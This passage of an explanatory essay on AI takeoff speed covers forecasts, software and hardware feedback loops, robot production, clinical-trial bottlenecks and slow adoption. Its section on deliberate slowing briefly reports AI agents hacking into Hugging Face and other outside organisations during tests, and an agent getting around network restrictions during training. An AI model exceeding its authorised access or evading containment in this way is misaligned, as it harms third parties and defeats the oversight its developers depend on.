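This is a good reason to expect a large speed-up at the start of automation. It is weaker evidence about how long the speed-up would last, because a backlog of missed ideas runs out. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable comparison, because checking a proof doesn't require a large training run.

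In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast and a slow view of takeoff, both starting with fully automated scientific thinking in mid-2028. Both include a feedback loop that speeds up over time. It takes months in the fast view, where software is enough, and years in the slow view, where AI also has to automate physical production. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the catastrophic risks expect neither, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or only stop it from slowing down.

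| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Computing hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI can do all jobs | About 3 years | Grows |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI matches professionals at nearly all cognitive work | AI greatly surpasses them | 1 to 12 months | Grows |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Fixed for training |
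| AI Futures Project, 2025 (Lifland) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Grows |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | None | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 | Fixed |
| Planned Obsolescence, fast view | Full cognitive automation of science | Vastly superhuman AI | Months | Not needed for the loop |
| Planned Obsolescence, slow view | Full cognitive automation of science | A world transformed by new technology | Years | AI automates production |
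| Patel, 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches or surpasses the best experts in every field | Little more than a year | Not specified |

The end point that Patel calls superintelligence is close to where Davidson's estimate of 1 to 12 months begins, so their figures cover mostly different periods and someone could accept both. Kokotajlo and Lifland's year also includes several months before AI can do all AI research. If the count starts at their superhuman researcher, the median dates are about nine months apart, which is within Davidson's range.

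### Three inputs that change the answer

Forecasts of takeoff depend especially on how much automation speeds up software progress at the start, how r changes after that, and how far software can improve on fixed hardware. A simplified example shows how much each factor can matter. Suppose AI software must double in quality 12 times, a roughly 4,000-fold improvement, to go from expert level to far beyond it. The number 12 is arbitrary because nobody knows how large the gap is. A doubling takes 4.5 months at the pace before automation, and λ is 1 in every case.

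| Case | Speed-up at the start | Returns to research effort (r) | Limit of software gains | Time for 12 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff | 5-fold | 1.4 throughout | More than 12 doublings away | 4.5 months |
| No jump at the start | None | 1.4 throughout | More than 12 doublings away | 23 months |
| Falling returns | 5-fold | Starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.1 per doubling | More than 12 doublings away | 19 months |
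| Low returns | 5-fold | 0.7 throughout | More than 12 doublings away | 7.4 years |
| Nearby limit | 5-fold | 1.4 until the limit | 9 doublings away | 3.3 years |

A larger initial speed-up would shorten every stage of the takeoff in proportion. In the example from Chan and colleagues, progress starts at today's pace and becomes ten times faster after 17 months. If progress started at five times today's pace, the same tenfold increase would take about three and a half months. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a 25-fold speed-up once AI can replace human researchers. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but that is with partial automation, so the estimate doesn't show how large the speed-up from full automation would be.

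Changes in r are harder to detect early. In the case with falling returns, the first eight doublings take about five months, compared with four in the fast takeoff, so the two would look similar for most of that period. But the last two doublings take 11 months. Six months of very fast progress after automation would therefore be weak evidence that superintelligence was only weeks away.

In the case with a nearby limit, software provides nine doublings in about four months and then stops improving. The remaining three have to come from more hardware, which takes three years if the supply doubles annually. A takeoff can therefore be fast for the first few months and still take years to finish, even if r stays high until software reaches its limit.

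### How far software can improve

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that limit. Davidson and Houlden used the human brain's efficiency as a reference point. They asked various people how software might become more efficient than the brain and by how much, and other people then reviewed the answers. After one reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements could be possible, they included those too, to avoid setting the limit too low.

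In a LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors called the resulting estimates "especially speculative". He accepted that the true uncertainty is much larger than the range used in the simulations. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions, so the 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year may be too low.

A more distant limit doesn't necessarily make takeoff faster at first. In the fast-takeoff case, moving the limit from 13 doublings away to 40 has no effect on the first 12 doublings if r stays the same. It has more effect on how far AI could go beyond expert level before it needs better hardware. But r probably declines as the limit gets closer, so a more distant limit would also help keep r high for longer.

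### Deliberate slowing

Several of these forecasts assume that nobody chooses to slow down. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when superhuman coders will arrive, assumes no slowdowns by governments or AI companies. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The project now forecasts what would happen if AI progress went as fast as is technically feasible.

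AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

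In September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. This kind of pause affects the self-improvement loop more directly than a pause on training alone, which lets a company's existing AI systems keep looking for improvements to use later. Without tools, those systems can't write and test code, so their research slows down too.

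These pauses lasted weeks or had no announced end date, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for an extra year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

A one-year delay before AI reaches expert level would mostly postpone the start of takeoff, but the same delay during a takeoff that would otherwise last one year would double its length. A two-year delay would triple it. Cotra argues for slowing down during takeoff because society might then get a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

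Regulators could also limit the speed directly. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. In the fast-takeoff example, a limit of one doubling every two months would lengthen the takeoff from 4.5 months to two years. Enforcing it would require a measure of software quality that companies couldn't easily manipulate, and no such measure exists. Limits on computing power might be easier to check, and the AI Futures Project can now use its model to estimate how they would affect takeoff.

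A pause by one company does little to lengthen takeoff if a close competitor continues. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend preparing ways to verify agreements before anyone needs them. They also warn that slowing AI would delay its benefits, and that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

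## From better software to new physical technology and industry

A software takeoff could finish before a single new factory opens. Most of the forecasts in the previous section estimate how many months AI will take to far exceed human experts, and hospitals, power stations and production lines would barely change in that time. How they change after that depends on how much of the work AI can take over and how much has to wait for construction, experiments and permission. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because scientists need time to run experiments, companies need supply chains for specialised materials, and some new products have to satisfy regulators.

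### Three loops with different cycle times

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could help produce more or better AI. The cycle times below are rough.

| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Hours for a better tool, months for a newly trained model |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the equipment that makes them | A year or more for a new design, longer for a new manufacturing process |
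| Chip production | The number of chips, through more factories and equipment | Several years |

If the software loop is strong enough, it can produce an explosion without better chips or more chip production. If it fades, better chips might keep progress accelerating, since existing factories can often make a new design. If that isn't enough, AI and robots would have to expand chip production, which takes longest because it includes mining, construction and toolmaking.

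TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production there about three and a half years later, in late 2024. Even in a finished plant, a silicon wafer takes around three months to go through hundreds of processing steps.

Data centres can be built much faster. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, though it moved into an empty factory and used gas turbines on site while it waited for more grid power. Getting a grid connection can take longer than construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation.

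A year-long takeoff would end long before a chip plant started on its first day could produce any chips. But the supply of AI chips can grow faster than construction times suggest. It has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI companies can outbid other customers for the output of existing factories, and each new generation of chips does more work. Once AI companies are buying most of the advanced chips, outbidding others no longer helps, and growth depends much more on new plants.

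### How hardware can rescue a weak software loop

The growth equation used so far covers one field, AI software, with a single r. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several fields, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips let a developer run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research and computing power, which raise output further. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

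A much simpler case with two fields shows why the links between them matter. Suppose that the amount of AI labour is proportional to software quality multiplied by chip quality, and that spending on chips stays constant. If r for software is 0.7, 1% more AI labour eventually makes software 0.7% better. That adds only 0.7% to AI labour, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. If AI also works on chips, and the same 1% increase in labour eventually makes them 0.5% better, AI labour grows by 1.2% in total and the rounds get larger.

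When AI does only part of the research, each field contributes its r multiplied by the share of its research that AI does. Growth accelerates if these contributions add up to more than 1. This rule assumes that the elasticity of substitution between AI's tasks and people's tasks is 1, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

Chips could contribute a lot because the returns to chip research have been high. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014 while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips was about 5. At that value, automating a tenth of chip research would add 0.5 to the total, which is enough to rescue the software loop in the example. Returns may well fall as chips approach physical limits.

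The full model also includes the rest of the economy. Whether growth is explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in technologies such as algorithms and hardware, and what share of tasks AI has automated in each sector. Davidson and colleagues report in their summary that if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate and automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, though the figure in the May working paper was five.

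"Explosive" describes the shape of growth in the model. The speed depends on how far the economy is past the threshold, and an economy just past it could take many decades to show explosive growth. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. As with other singularities, the equations will stop applying before output becomes infinite.

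Neither the six-year figure nor the 13% threshold accounts for tasks that people still have to do and that hold back the rest. Both rely on the assumption that more of one task can always make up for less of another. The table shows what happens without that assumption when AI does 13% of all tasks, measured by their share of the economy, and everything else stays the same.

| Increase in output of the automated tasks | Total output, elasticity of 1 | Total output, elasticity of 0.5 |
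| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 1.35 times | 1.13 times |
| 1,000-fold | 2.5 times | 1.15 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6 times | 1.15 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even a millionfold increase adds only 15% to total output. Anyone who doubts the 13% threshold probably has this result in mind.

### The slowest tasks

Economists call tasks of this kind weak links. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies the idea to AI, building on an older observation by William Baumol. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of spending tends to shrink. The industries that are still slow to improve then make up more of the economy and set the pace of growth.

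The name comes from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts Charles Jones's standard illustration, the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the shuttle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

Computing is Jones's main evidence that whole economies can behave like this. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and US growth stayed at around 2% a year. The abstract of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) very quickly, while a person still decides which matrix to invert.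 Jones concludes that the large gains come only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

He also estimates that, with an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite amount of software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of the country's output. This is a good argument against expecting much from better versions of today's software. It is less convincing for AI that can do jobs outside software, because that AI could affect far more than 2% of the economy.

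Jones and Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) lets that share grow. They examined past growth in important sectors of the US economy and found that, on individual tasks, the productivity of machines has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. (An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives at least 5 points, on a somewhat different comparison.) The benefit of automation therefore comes mainly from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster than people, and it continues to grow long after the switch.

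Their results are much less dramatic than the six-year singularity. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites output that is 4% higher by 2040, or under 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and a growth explosion that might be detectable sometime after 2100. But in the same model's fastest scenario, which assumes something like Moore's Law everywhere, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). At that rate, output doubles in less than six years, much faster than in any period on record.

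Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040, mainly because automation may come earlier than Jones allows for. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that AI hasn't automated, so halving that share doubles the ceiling. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, the unautomated share has to shrink by about 23% a year, compared with about 2% a year for 2% growth.

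Weak links therefore make economic growth depend on how quickly AI takes over new tasks, rather than how good it becomes at the old ones. That is why Davidson and colleagues, who also consider bottlenecks important, still find that fast enough automation can produce explosive growth. The history of computing doesn't rule this out, because computers became enormously faster at calculation while people kept doing most other kinds of work. The past half-century is a good guide to future growth if a few weak links last for decades, but a poor one if AI removes them one after another.

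### Robots that build robots

Much of the remaining work is physical, so the reply to the weak-link argument depends on robots. Damon Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since controlling a machine from a distance is a kind of remote work. If so, physical work would be automated soon after all office work was. The argument is stronger for running existing machines than for inventing cheap, dexterous and durable robot hands, which takes engineering and testing as well as intelligence.

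Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for instance by guiding an inexperienced person through a repair. Robots then run factories without human labour. Finally, nanotechnology uses extremely small machines to build almost anything that physics permits.

By directing human workers, AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. *The Industrial Explosion* reaches this estimate by multiplying a doubling of each worker's productivity, a tripling from better-run organisations and a doubling of the number of manual workers. All three factors are guesses, and multiplying them is generous because the extra workers would need machines and materials. If labour has a weight of 0.6 in production and machinery stays the same, twice as many workers produce only about 1.5 times as much. The fourfold limit from Davidson's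 2023 model seems a safer figure for the first year or two.

The second stage matters more because robots can make more robots. The research group Forethought measures the speed of this stage by the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. It estimates a doubling time of about a year with current physical technology, once AI has taken over all cognitive labour. Binder reaches a similar result using input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry uses to make its products. He estimates how quickly an economy could reproduce all its equipment if labour were free. In Forethought's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post AGI Growth*, his main estimate is that output would double roughly once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

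The basic calculation compares the value of what machines produce with the value of the machines themselves. Suppose the machines in an automated economy produce goods worth 69% of their own value each year, and all of those goods immediately become new machines. The stock of machines then doubles every year. Growth would be slower if some of the output went to consumers or if new equipment took a long time to build.

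| Delay before new equipment starts work | Doubling time if all output is reinvested | Doubling time if half is reinvested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 year | 2 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 4 years |

The time in the last row is close to how long the Arizona chip plant took to build. Robots need chips, so an economy that could assemble a robot in a day might still have to wait for new chip plants. Even so, a doubling time of four years would count as the early part of a slow takeoff under Christiano's test.

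Builders could also shorten the delay by putting up cheap, disposable infrastructure, which Binder argues a fast-growing economy would want. When production doubles every year, a shed that takes a month to build and lasts five years can be a better investment than a solid building that takes three years and lasts fifty. This approach is less helpful for chip plants, where a little dust or vibration can ruin the product.

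Robots are still a long way from making themselves. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production is doubling every six months, but the base is so small that this rate is unreliable. Production of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, while production of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles only every eight years.

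Epoch AI's estimates assume that people still run the factories, so they show what industry can do without an explosion. Sudden demand has sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone manufacturing after the invasion of Ukraine. A similar shock would mean doubling times of about 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types. A doubling time of around a year is therefore not outlandish, at least for a while and for one product. Keeping it up across mines, power stations and machine tools at once would be much harder, because they could not all draw workers and materials away from other industries as wartime factories could.

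Humanoid production would have to double 16 times to grow from 16,000 a year to a billion a year. That would take eight years at the current pace of one doubling every six months, or 16 years at one doubling a year. Converting car factories could skip several early doublings, but even if an industrial explosion began the day AI mastered robotics, it would probably still take years to become obvious in total economic output.

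Energy would eventually limit this growth too. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times that much from the Sun. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in under 13 years. Even with better efficiency, annual doubling on Earth could last little more than a decade. Long before then, power stations would have to multiply about as fast as factories, and the five-year wait for a grid connection would be too long. Where governments allowed it, companies would probably build generators and solar panels next to the factories, as xAI did with its turbines.

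### A drug designed in a day

Medicine is a hard test for both arguments because AI might design a drug almost instantly, but testing it in people takes time for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Suppose a new drug normally takes 12 years, with three for design, one for laboratory and animal tests, seven for trials in people and one for regulatory review. If AI designs it in a day, about a thousand times faster, the total falls by a quarter, to nine years.

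Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far less time to design than to test and authorise. The company settled on the design in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome of the virus. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Although governments treated it as an emergency and paid for manufacturing before the trial results were in, the process took about 11 months, and a faster design could have saved only a few days of that.

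Eleven months is also close to a best case. The vaccine trial finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease that researchers could soon compare infections in the two groups. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia can't finish that quickly, because participants may take years to develop symptoms with or without the drug. If the benefit takes five years to appear, adding more AI scientists won't make it appear sooner.

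Robots remove some of the other delays. They could run laboratory tests day and night, perhaps cutting that year of laboratory work to a few months, and build the factories that make the drug while the trials are still under way. With the design done in a day and the laboratory work in three months, the drug would take a little over eight years. Almost all of that time would go to trials and review, as the weak-link argument predicts, and more robots would barely shorten it.

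But here the weak link delays progress without necessarily limiting how much medicine improves. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials in people never reach the market. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many new drugs. AI could also design hundreds of promising drugs in its first year, and if hospitals could test them all at once, they would become available together about eight years later. Patients would see little change for most of a decade, then a lot within a short time. The next constraint would be the number of patients willing to join trials, particularly for rare diseases.

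AI might also shorten the trials. Researchers sometimes measure an early sign of a drug's effect, such as a change in the blood, instead of the outcome that matters to patients. Better biological models could supply more of these signs. Researchers would still need long-term data from people to show that each sign predicts the real outcome, though existing medical records might hold some of it. If regulators accepted early signs that cut seven years of trials to two, the drug in the example would arrive after a little more than three years. Almost all of that gain would come from changing what counts as adequate evidence, so it depends on regulators at least as much as on AI.

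The same delays don't apply to someone who wants to cause harm. AI could also speed up the design of viruses, and Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads on its own. Jones similarly argues that breaking one link in the economy can do serious damage, while improving life may require progress on nearly all of them. A slow industrial transition would therefore delay cures for years without delaying engineered diseases as much.

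## The transition without a runaway loop, and why it could take decades

Clinical trials would delay new drugs even after a software explosion. Without an explosion, the AI that designs the drugs would also arrive more slowly. AI might still do much of the research on its successors, but the acceleration would not sustain itself, and the pace of progress would depend on how fast the supply of people, money and computing power grew. About half of Tadepalli's simulations ended this way.

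A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI development is in this state now. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has made it about 9% more productive, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6. That is somewhat higher than the middle of METR's range implies, but below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the productivity gain per point has been rising, so the current estimate is a less reliable guide to the next few years than to the present.

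### Progress at the pace of its inputs

When growth is steady, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of software quality. Suppose total effort, human and AI together, grows 30% a year, which means it doubles every 2.6 years. If r is 1.39, as in the earlier 17-month example, software quality doubles about every 1.9 years, and nine doublings take about 17 years.

Both examples use the same λ and β, but in this one effort grows 30% a year no matter how good the software gets. It would take about 23 years to complete the 12 doublings used earlier as a stand-in for the distance from expert level to far beyond it.

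| Growth in research effort | Nine doublings if r is 1.39 | Nine doublings if r is 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a year | 47 years | 94 years |
| 30% a year | 17 years | 34 years |
| Doubles every year | 6.5 years | 13 years |
| Triples every year | 4 years | 8 years |

The growth rate of effort matters more here than r does. Halving r doubles the time the transition takes, but it takes more than eleven times as long if effort grows 10% a year than if it triples every year.

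A feedback loop too weak to run away can still shorten these times. If people and hardware alone produced the 30% growth, and AI added a loop of strength 0.44, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast, and nine doublings would take a little under ten years.

Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls by 45%. Another tenfold improvement in the same process raises the total reduction only to 49.5%, because the other process hasn't changed. Someone who saw the first improvement might think an explosion had begun, even though most of the available gain had already happened.

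AI could still become very powerful without a runaway loop. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's sceptical article, says in his introduction that he is agnostic about an explosion and isn't sure how much it matters in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Fourteen years of steady exponential growth can produce very large gains, particularly if it starts from systems that already do much of a research laboratory's work.

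### How long the inputs can keep growing

Research effort is now growing much faster than 30% a year. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. The bottom rows of the table are therefore closer to current conditions, and the 17-year figure describes what happens after input growth slows.

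Growth in research effort has to slow down eventually. A company with 2,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would need 39 million after nine years, several times the number of researchers in the world across all fields. AI labour can replace some of them, but it runs on chips, which cost money.

Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing and triples its spending annually. In five years it would be spending about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of what the US economy now produces. Better chips provide some of the growth in computing power, so spending may not have to rise as fast. If it only doubles each year, the company reaches about the same level after eight years. On these assumptions, computing power could keep growing at its present pace for several more years but not for decades, unless the economy grows much faster.

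Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on computing power. Other limits may apply sooner. Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer, and Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis projecting that training runs will stop getting longer by around 2027. The supply of internet text is due to fall behind demand a year or so later. Neither limit would stop progress, but each would remove a source of past growth. No one has a reliable estimate of when growth in total inputs will slow.

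Some recent growth also came from a one-time shift of existing chips to new uses, which speeds up research for a while without adding to total compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start, and it can't grow 100-fold again if it is above 1% now.

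AI companies could postpone the slowdown by earning more. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, with some companies growing faster, though investors still fund much of their spending. If each improvement in AI brings in enough money to buy the chips for the next, progress can stay fast, or even accelerate, with a fairly weak software loop. But customers have to find the systems useful enough to pay for them, so growth in inputs depends partly on adoption.

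### From invention to everyday use

The best-known argument that adoption will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they think a normal technology can have unpredictable effects. In a companion piece from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely expected manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised.

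Their argument separates AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides on the essay give an example of each stage. Large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. In early adoption, individuals use such a product to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change how they do things to take advantage of the technology, as with extremely personalised software. Recursive self-improvement speeds up invention directly, but it speeds up the later stages only if AI also makes products, habits and institutions change faster.

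The next premise is that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly did very well on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. A company that wants to use AI for legal work has to find out how often it invents precedents, who will check for them, and whether checking takes longer than doing the work without AI. Benchmark scores could therefore rise quickly while the amount of work businesses can safely delegate grows much more slowly.

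Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and that in such fields it can lag decades behind what the technology can do. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to demand long trials.

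Slow adoption also slows product improvement, because developers learn from use. Self-driving cars needed years on real roads to encounter rare situations, and companies could expand their fleets only as the cars proved safe. Each stage of use produced the data needed for the next. More intelligence could help a developer learn more from every mile, but the cars would still have to drive those miles.

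They use the history of electricity in factories to support their last premise, that organisations have to change the way they work before they get most of the benefit of AI.

### The electric factory

When Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying lower Manhattan in 1882, electricity was mainly a cleaner and safer alternative to gas light, as the investment firm HB Wealth (2026) recounts. Motors, lifts, refrigeration and assembly lines came later, and each made a power supply more valuable. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

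Factory owners had good reasons to wait. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. Other owners kept their steam engines because the engines still ran well.

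The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required instead of crowding them around a shaft, stop one machine without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. These changes required new factories, engineers who could design them, and cheap power from utilities. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after Pearl Street, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

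If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it would reach half of its eventual use in industry around 2060. This would be true even if the technology were easy to build, because most of the delay came after the invention worked. A software explosion in 2028 would therefore not necessarily bring the date much closer.

The comparison explains why early gains can be small even if later ones are large. It is weaker as evidence about how long AI will take, because much of the delay came from buildings and engines that lasted for decades, and an office that runs on software has much less to replace.

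### Adoption so far

Businesses are adopting AI faster than factories adopted electric motors, though most use is still shallow. In late 2023, fewer than 4% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. On a broader question the Bureau introduced later, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, about six points a year, half of US firms would use AI by about 2031. But these figures count a firm that occasionally uses AI to draft an email the same as one that uses it to run its accounts.

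McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how deeply organisations use AI. Of the 1,719 people who responded in May and June, nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The share of organisations expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

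Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said that AI made them personally more productive. About 6% reported large gains, and their organisations were more likely to have redesigned the way they worked instead of adding AI to existing routines. The difference resembles that between giving every machine its own motor and attaching one motor to the old shaft. This correlation doesn't prove that redesign causes the gains, since well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at benefiting from AI.

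A survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite found even smaller effects. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may be poor forecasters who underestimate AI's effects, but McKinsey's respondents overestimated how often it would cut jobs. The share who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about twice the share who reported a year later that it had.

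Programming is the most informative case because AI is so good at it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and measured several steps between writing code and releasing software.

| Output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
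| --- | --- |
| Saved sets of code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The gap between the first and last rows is slightly overstated. The 180% increase in commits includes agents that work on their own, but the researchers didn't estimate those agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still more than four times the increase in releases.

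Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25. With an elasticity this low, writing code faster soon stops helping. If, for illustration, the two had equal weights in a single step, an unlimited supply of AI code would raise that step's output by just 26%.

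The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, and sharply in two. Yet the total use that new apps get in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people take time to find and adopt new ones. The study can't determine which.

The 30% figure also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the benefit has gone. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding agents. None of those programs would appear in an app store. The figure is good evidence of a bottleneck in publicly released software, but it probably understates what AI has done for software as a whole.

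### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Firms might need to reorganise much less for AI workers than they did for electric motors. A capable AI agent could use the same email, documents and programs as the employee it replaced, so the firm could keep its procedures. The agent could also do some of the reorganising, such as moving old records into a new system or writing the tests that a cautious manager wants to see. If adoption is slow now because AI can't yet do whole jobs, adoption could speed up abruptly once AI can do them.

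How much this would help depends on the share of work that has to stay human. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies Amdahl's law to this. If a fifth of the work must stay with people, AI can speed up the whole by at most five times. Published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time today, and according to the essay, none of them measures the minimum human time the work requires. A manager who spends two hours a day approving invoices because the firm has always required it could perhaps stop tomorrow, while the law may require a surgeon's signature for another 30 years.

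Firms that are slow to change might also lose out to new ones that rely on AI from the start. If AI-run firms had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have most of it within six years, even if no established firm reorganised. This is a serious challenge to the electrification analogy, because much of the delay in electrification came from owners waiting for their old equipment to wear out, and new firms have no old equipment.

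There is little sign so far of AI-run start-ups displacing established firms. McKinsey found that large companies are increasing their use of agents while smaller ones are not, but its "smaller" group includes any firm with revenue below $1 billion, and few of those are AI-run start-ups. The app marketplaces show that cheap production does not guarantee customers. In banking or medicine, a new firm would also need licences and a record that clients trust. Displacement seems likely to start in software and other services where customers can easily switch providers.

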